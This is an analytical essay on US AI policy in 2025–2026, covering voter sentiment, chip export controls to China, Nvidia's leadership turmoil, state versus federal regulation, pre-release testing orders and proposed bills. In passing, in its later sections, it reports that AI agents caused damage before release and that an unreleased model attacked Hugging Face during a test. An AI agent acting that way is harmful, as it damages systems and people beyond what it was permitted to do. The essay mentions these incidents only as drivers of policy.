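Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly. The question combines safety with data security, which is popular in its own right. It also doesn't mention China, and someone who accepts slower progress might change their mind if told that China would take the lead, so the result doesn't show whether voters accept the race argument. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes a cross-party consensus that Congress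 should set more rules.

Most of the evidence about China comes from people who work on campaigns. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where the party needed it to. However, Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, stressed that data centres were important to national security, and in June he won his primary against an opponent who had tried to use a local project against him. Moore was appealing to Republicans, and his argument may not have worked on other voters.

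Unease about AI grew during 2026. In March 57% of voters told NBC News that its risks outweighed its benefits, and in NBC's exit poll in November two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Exit polling also found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Yet AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a survey Rogelberg reported in June. AI had become more prominent by November, but the questions also differed. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, whereas a ranking compares AI with issues such as the cost of living and health care. The exit-poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to what the models can do.

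### Data centres, jobs and extinction

Opposition to data centres was the easiest form of discontent to measure. Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Their objections include noise, water use and electricity bills. Gina Hinojosa, in the Texas governor's race, and Sherrod Brown, in the Ohio Senate race, used unease about data centres against Republicans and won.

People with these complaints don't necessarily support what Amodei wants. Someone who opposes a data centre because it might raise their electricity bill could be satisfied if the company paid for its own power or built elsewhere, but neither would make a model safer. Someone worried about losing their job might want to slow AI down even if every model passed its safety tests. A person who fears extinction might not object to a nearby data centre running a well-tested model.

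Some politicians did bring up extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He used the warning mainly to attack the people giving it. A voter could agree with him that technology executives are selfish and still think, like Huang, that AI poses no risk to humanity's survival.

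### What the Democratic victory says about AI

The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Shaunna Thomas, founder of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours regulation, attributed the win to the revolt against data centres and to the Republicans' closeness to the technology industry. Carson said the result would force both parties to be more critical of technology. Both run groups that benefit if politicians accept these claims.

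The issue of AI probably helped some Democrats, but their overall victory is poor evidence of how much. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Democrats gained across the country in 2026. In Alabama, Shomari Figures won even though Public First had supported his Republican opponent in the primary. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing Democrats who campaigned on it with similar Democrats who didn't. The ballot measures are better evidence because voters decided directly on data centres, though such votes tend to happen where opponents are already organised.

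The result weakens the threat that opposing the AI industry will end a political career. Rutinel campaigned on his work on AI laws in Colorado and unseated a Republican. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws, also won with help from Public First. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

Leading the Future may not need a Senate majority to get much of what it wants. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election that a regulation bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* reported early estimates of at least 54 seats for the Democrats. If that is about right, they will need some Republican votes to pass AI rules, which Trump could still veto.

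## How chip export policy was decided

An AI safety law would need 60 votes in the Senate, but a president can loosen or tighten chip exports without asking Congress. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides who gets a licence. Arguments over chips have therefore mostly taken place among officials and the executives who can get a meeting with them.

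### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to send China the best AI chips and many of the machines that make them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said a month earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data connection on its two best products and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In January 2025 a model that DeepSeek had trained on H800s made people doubt the controls.

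In July 2023 Huang and the heads of Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington to argue against tighter controls, and the industry's trade association publicly asked for no further restrictions. The administration tightened the controls anyway that October, dropping the test of connection speed and so bringing the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also restricted sales to overseas companies with Chinese headquarters, according to Head Topics. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 to comply with the new limits.

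The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China but didn't mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies therefore seemed free to rent chips abroad that they couldn't legally buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

### The worldwide rule of January 2025

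The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into tiers and would have limited how many chips most of them could buy. Nvidia called it "misguided", but the AI laboratories were more supportive. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, and Anthropic asked the Trump administration to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle tier could get without a licence. Microsoft, which builds data centres worldwide, wanted looser limits for friendly countries.

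In May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it wouldn't enforce the rule. Huang had asked for this, but he wasn't the only one. Sacks thought the limits would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing data-centre deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which were in the rule's middle tier. National Law Review criticised BIS for dropping the rule with no new controls ready. BIS took eighteen months to produce them.

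### The ban on the H20 and its reversal

In April 2025, at the height of Trump's tariff war with China, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. This amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. In July Huang met Trump at the White House, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

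Officials gave a different reason for the reversal. Lutnick said it was part of the deal that got the United States rare-earth magnets from China, and Bessent called the ban a "negotiating chip" in his talks with Beijing. Both accounts could be true, since Huang may have persuaded Trump that the H20 was worth trading away. CBS News reported that Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from AI chip sales in China.

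Huang won that argument against the hawks but gained little from it. Beijing questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Lutnick had adopted Huang's argument more openly than any other cabinet member, but the Financial Times reported that his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior Chinese officials. If so, the remark helped to spoil the sale.

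### Trump's permission for the H200

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the next easing to Trump's summit with Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's Blackwell. According to The Wall Street Journal, Rubio, Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had all advised him against selling Blackwell. In December he allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is older than Blackwell but much better than the H20, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The decision gave Huang part of what he wanted while still keeping the best chips out of China, as the hawks wanted.

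Collecting the 25% was legally difficult, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids charging for a licence. The administration therefore required H200s from Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China, so that it could charge an import tariff. Independent laboratories also had to test the chips in the United States.

That winter Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, which compete for those chips, backed it. Huang lobbied against it, and lawmakers left it out of the annual defence bill.

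The rule BIS issued in January 2026 still gave American buyers some protection. According to Financial Express, exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers. The rule also ended the presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, and had them judge each application separately instead. Nvidia had consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about proposed licence terms, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), but it is unclear whether their advice changed anything.

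Some Democrats suspect that Nvidia bought the decision. The company gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom about a month before he approved the H200 for export. Huang testified in December 2026 that the two were unrelated, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He also said that the White House had asked for the money, WXXI News reported. The timing is suspicious, but Trump had also met Xi only weeks before the decision, so the timing can't show whether the donation or the meeting mattered.

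### Licences and deliveries

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the administration's chip licensing records on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He used a power in the 2018 act, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,000, or about a quarter. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and a rival made by AMD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

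Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. The Pentagon lists all four as having links to the Chinese military. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review.

But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", and far fewer chips had arrived than were approved.

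| Time in 2026 | What had reached China |
|---|---|
| May | No H200s, although about ten companies had permission to buy them |
| July | "Very few", according to Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS |
| August to October | $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related Nvidia chips sold |
| Early November | About 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them |

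Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia was asking about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $16 billion. Nvidia therefore can't have counted most of them as sales by late October, unless the reported number is much too high.

Bessent blamed the low H200 sales on a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers as China built up its own chip industry, The Straits Times reported. His explanation is hard to reconcile with applications for 3.4 million chips, even if many would never have become orders. Chinese companies apparently wanted H200s, and their government stopped most of them from getting any.

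### Bessent, Lutnick and rented compute

By late 2026 the main dispute inside the administration was over Chinese companies renting chips in other countries. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reported that Bessent had spent months pushing to stop this, and that Rubio and Greer also wanted strict rules. Lutnick, whose department oversees chip exports, preferred a lighter approach. Trump's efforts to get on with Xi and advisers who were sceptical of economic conflict with Beijing slowed the decision.

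The split became public in November, when Bessent told a television interviewer that the Commerce Department "has the pen", implying that Lutnick could act if he wanted to. Trump described the two views to reporters as "you don't want to insult China" and "do what you have to do", and said neither was right or wrong.

Bessent won just before Trump left for Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually credit another department with writing their rules, and the phrase reads as though Lutnick's staff wanted to make clear that they hadn't written this one. Bessent later played down the disagreement and said everyone was following Trump's instructions.

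Bessent had defended trading away the H20 ban in 2025, and Lutnick had reportedly opposed selling Blackwell chips, so calling one man a hawk and the other a dove would be too simple.

BIS filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H200s.

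A Chinese company could run a modest service on 700 chips but couldn't train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands. The rule counts data centres that share computing work as one. The company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of smuggling is high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

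BIS also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review. If that is right, some data-centre owners may have broken the law without knowing it.

The administration cracked down on remote access two months after Amodei asked for it, even though the president called the danger Amodei warned about a hoax. Amodei may not have influenced the decision, because Bessent had his own reasons for it and had been working on it for months.

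### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would run the company until the board found a successor. His affair with Alice Huang mattered to chip policy because of her past at Megaspeed and because she was suspected of being a spy, a suspicion Beijing calls groundless. According to IBTimes Australia's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*, lawmakers who wanted stricter controls said his departure removed one of the strongest voices against such controls.

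Five days after he resigned, Kress announced the unexplained halt to H200 shipments. Dilin Wu, an analyst at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators, CBS News reported. If so, Nvidia gave up little to do it. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA.

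The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the same day that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it reinstated him six days later. Nvidia confirmed that the vote followed "input from senior levels of the United States government", which satisfied the board that his return posed no national security risk. According to KPBS, Huang testified that Vance had phoned him to offer these assurances, and that he had told the board about the offer. Orton reported that Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed at the time.

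Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that its members were easy to convince once the share price started to fall.

Huang's return did not loosen the chip rules. That week the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require customers to use software that tracks its chips. It had earlier opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have made location checks compulsory.

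On 1 December Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He said "I do not recall" 138 times. He had received a White House memo with advice on his testimony, including a reminder to be "thoughtful". Two days later Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee accused him of endangering national security, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Huang was again asking to be allowed to sell chips in China, but Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) described the halt to H200 shipments as still in force.

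### What explains the decisions

The four main explanations for these changes are Huang's lobbying, Trump's dealings with Xi, the strength of the hawks in government, and China's refusal to buy. The first three can be compared with the decisions.

| Decision | Did Huang get what he wanted? | State of relations with Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls, October 2023 | No | Tense, with a summit a month away |
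| H20 ban, April 2025 | No | Tariff war |
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Yes | Tariff truce |
| H20 ban reversed, July 2025 | Yes | Deal on rare earths |
| H200 allowed but not Blackwell, December 2025 | Partly | Just after a summit |
| Limits on rented compute, November 2026 | No | Just before a summit |

Huang's lobbying alone can't explain the changes, because he opposed the controls throughout. He lost under Biden and won several times under Trump, who wanted things to offer Xi and had advisers sympathetic to Huang's argument. Huang probably affected which chips Trump considered offering, since it's hard to see why the H200 would have been among them otherwise.

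Trump's dealings with Xi fit the timing better. He banned the H20 during the tariff war, allowed it again after a truce, and approved the H200 after a summit. His wish to avoid a quarrel also helps explain why Bessent had to wait months for the rule on rented compute. But it doesn't explain why he let BIS issue the rule just before he met Xi in Shenzhen, or why he kept refusing to sell Blackwell.

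The hawks' influence explains both decisions. They have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China under two presidents, even while losing arguments about weaker ones. The scandal probably helped them in November, as did a March case in which prosecutors accused three people connected to the server maker Super Micro of scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. But the rule on rented compute and its explanation run to 132 pages, too many to have been written in the four days after Huang resigned. The scandal more likely affected the rule's timing than its content.

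Huang won a large victory on licensing in December 2025. The administration approved hundreds of thousands of chips before it could know how few Beijing would let in. China's refusal to buy then kept deliveries low, so Beijing did more to limit Huang's victory than the American hawks did.

Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. The Chip Security Act gained support after the scandal, and lawmakers may add it to this year's defence bill. Lutnick is due to answer questions from the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more hearings once his party takes control in January, and wants to question Lutnick, Rubio and Nvidia's directors.

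## How rules for AI companies at home were decided

Trump could loosen or tighten chip export rules without Congress, but he couldn't repeal a state law. By December 2026, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models, so the only binding rules written specifically for them came from the states. Company leaders argued over whether the federal government should override those rules, whether officials should test models before release, and how far voluntary promises could replace law.

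### The ten-year bar on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people noticed the clause until after the vote. Woolf reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the clause.

Much of the industry wanted the clause. OpenAI had complained to the White House about state laws that March, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the clause. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, arguing that ten years was far too long when AI might change the world within two. He asked for a national transparency standard instead.

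His allies had other reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, thought the clause would undo a law protecting children that her colleagues had just passed. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, wrote with 16 other governors that they supported Trump's vision of American AI dominance but not the loss of their own powers. Union leaders, Bannon and Bernie Sanders also opposed the clause. These people could work together because they agreed that states should be free to pass AI laws, even if they disagreed about extinction or what a good law would contain.

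The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to one in July, but the fight was closer than that. The budget bill was a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so the Democrats needed four Republican votes to remove the clause. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels. Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter, that would have cut the ban to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others angrily contacted her office. Once Blackburn opposed the clause, it was doomed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A few populist Republicans probably decided the result, and Amodei's article is unlikely to have mattered much to them.

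### Pressure on the states

Trump tried again that November, calling for a single federal standard and warning that China could "easily catch" the United States otherwise, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). Republican leaders then failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill.

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relied on lawsuits and funding conditions instead. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The order also asked for a draft federal law that would exempt state child-safety rules, which addressed Paxton's complaint but not Amodei's.

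The pressure may have worked in two states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. The state replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled. Colorado's governor had doubted the original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hurried him.

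Other states went ahead with their own AI laws. A month after the Senate vote, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy. About a week after Trump's order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which gives the largest developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

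The companies had more influence over the content of state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and the governor vetoed it. A year later California adopted SB 53, a milder law that focused on disclosure and that Anthropic endorsed.

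Even a disclosure law gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. In September 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its Astra models (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*).

### Testing before release

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave officials no power to block a release. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and took more than 16 months to issue a full order of his own, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

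Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation continued the voluntary testing that began under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the center early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

By then Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company feared hackers would use it against power grids and hospitals. White House officials drafted an order on testing such models and invited company leaders to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him in the hours before the ceremony, and he called it off. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes Trump saying that the United States was leading China and that he hadn't liked parts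 of the order. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Semafor reported that OpenAI had supported the order.

The draft wouldn't have created a licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that it disclaimed any mandatory authority over the industry, and a few phone calls were still enough to stop it. Musk's part is the hardest to explain, because he fears losing control of AI and had supported SB 1047, a much stricter measure, less than two years earlier.

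On 2 June, Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as powerful, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Those tests don't cover loss of control or help with biological weapons, the dangers Amodei stresses most. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

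### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for several weeks. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers, Nolan reported.

This didn't contradict the June order. Trump had said only that the order created no licensing power, and the order left powers under other laws untouched. Export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An administration that opposed mandatory testing could therefore still take a model off the market without first publishing a standard.

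In August the White House agreed on a voluntary testing framework with the largest companies but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either term. Smaller laboratories feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

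Under one reported term, the developer's own employees would have only limited access to a model while officials review it, which is stricter than many public proposals. That could matter for safety, because OpenAI's agents caused damage in July, before the model behind them was released.

Supporters and opponents of regulation both disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies could read wouldn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wanted a civilian agency to do the testing in public view.

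### Three designs for a regulator

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier models that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares each plan to an existing regulator:

- **Amodei** wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block a dangerous model from the start.
- **Hassabis** wants something like FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. Reviews would begin as voluntary and might later become a condition of selling a model.
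- **Altman** wants something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States would lead a forum that certified countries and companies, and those that didn't comply could lose access to models and markets.

Altman, Nadella and Musk praised the plan Hassabis published in July, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". It was the easiest plan for rivals to support because it postponed the hardest question, whether anyone could stop a release. FINRA is powerful because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. Without a similar law, a developer could ignore the new body's verdict.

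In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Amodei published his essay on pacing. According to Boak's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Altman added that the companies would need the government's help with coordination between countries.

Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that it was unclear which powers he meant, but the power used to suspend Anthropic's models is an obvious candidate.

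Vice-President Vance found it strange that so many AI companies were "begging" for regulation and suspected a Trojan horse. The leaders' agreement may therefore have hurt their case, because people who already worry about regulatory capture become more suspicious when the three largest laboratories want the same rules.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after rejecting new guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. The text is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four things that each company promised to do:

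1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and for hacking that nobody intended.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too.
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps act against a company that falsely told customers it had been audited, though probably not against one that openly skipped the audit. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

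The main promises weren't new either. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised Biden that outsiders would test their models before release. The 2026 version adds the board committee but sets no deadline for the outside check, so an auditor might not check a model until it is already on sale.

For both Huang and Amodei to sign it, the accord had to avoid what they disagree about. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is close to what Huang and Zuckerberg had argued all month. Amodei's central claim was that one company's caution isn't enough, but the accord contains nothing about limiting the speed of development. He did get a statement that it "may make sense"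 to turn the steps into law later.

Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign, although he had backed outside evaluators two weeks earlier. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD didn't sign either.

### What moved policy

The executives' clearest success was in May, when three of them helped to stop an order within a day. Trump already wanted to do what they asked, as one of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation". In July and September, the heads of the leading laboratories agreed that they needed binding rules, but they got a voluntary accord.

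New capabilities and accidents had more effect. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that models such as Mythos led officials to draft the June order. The attack on Hugging Face led to a bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Kahn thinks politicians became willing to discuss loss of control, after years of debating data centres and jobs, because of that attack, other incidents with agents and people's own experience of using them. But Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that followed.

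The election may have shifted Trump's position on AI regulation a little. Less than a week after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. His condition was that regulation mustn't let China pull far ahead, and he claimed that China doesn't restrict AI in this way, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). That claim was wrong, because Beijing requires tests for most new public models. It's unclear what guardrails Trump would accept, and he had already signed the accord before the election.

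State legislators did the most to decide these rules. They passed the only binding safety laws and gave the industry a reason to want a federal one. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company has more to gain from a national rule when it faces many different state rules. The leaders' support for national rules in 2026 may therefore be partly a response to state laws, as well as to fear of AI.

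### What the new Congress could pass

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer was only using it internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

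The bill's sponsors now disagree about preemption. In June they circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and 203 state lawmakers objected. The July bill would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. After the election, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte hasn't agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A floor would suit Amodei, who now wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. But companies wanted a federal law because state laws vary, and much of that variation would remain.

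Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, has a narrower bill. His AI Kill Switch Act, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. As written, it probably wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test and involved an unreleased model.

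Other members want to go further. Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers.

All of these bills need votes from the same Congress, where Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

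| To do this | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators could plausibly vote for a bill on audits or liability, given Hawley's record. Eleven would be much harder to find if Trump had vetoed the bill and called it a gift to China. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would have trouble getting even 60 votes, since many Democrats don't support it.

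The tech right is in no better position. A law that overrode state rules and did nothing else would need at least 16 Democratic senators to vote to end debate, and it would also have to pass the House, which Democrats control. Democrats now control the reconciliation process that Republicans tried to use in 2025, but it works only for budget measures, and Trump could veto the resulting bill.

A compromise would probably have to give companies a single set of rules strict enough to satisfy the states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested something similar in December, when he called for Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said on the same panel that the industry wanted a consistent national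 standard, not preemption for its own sake. The two could still disagree about how strict that standard should be.

States can act without waiting for either side. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's legislature. The White House helped stop the first version, and four months later he beat a sitting Republican in the primary for the state senate seat he went on to win.
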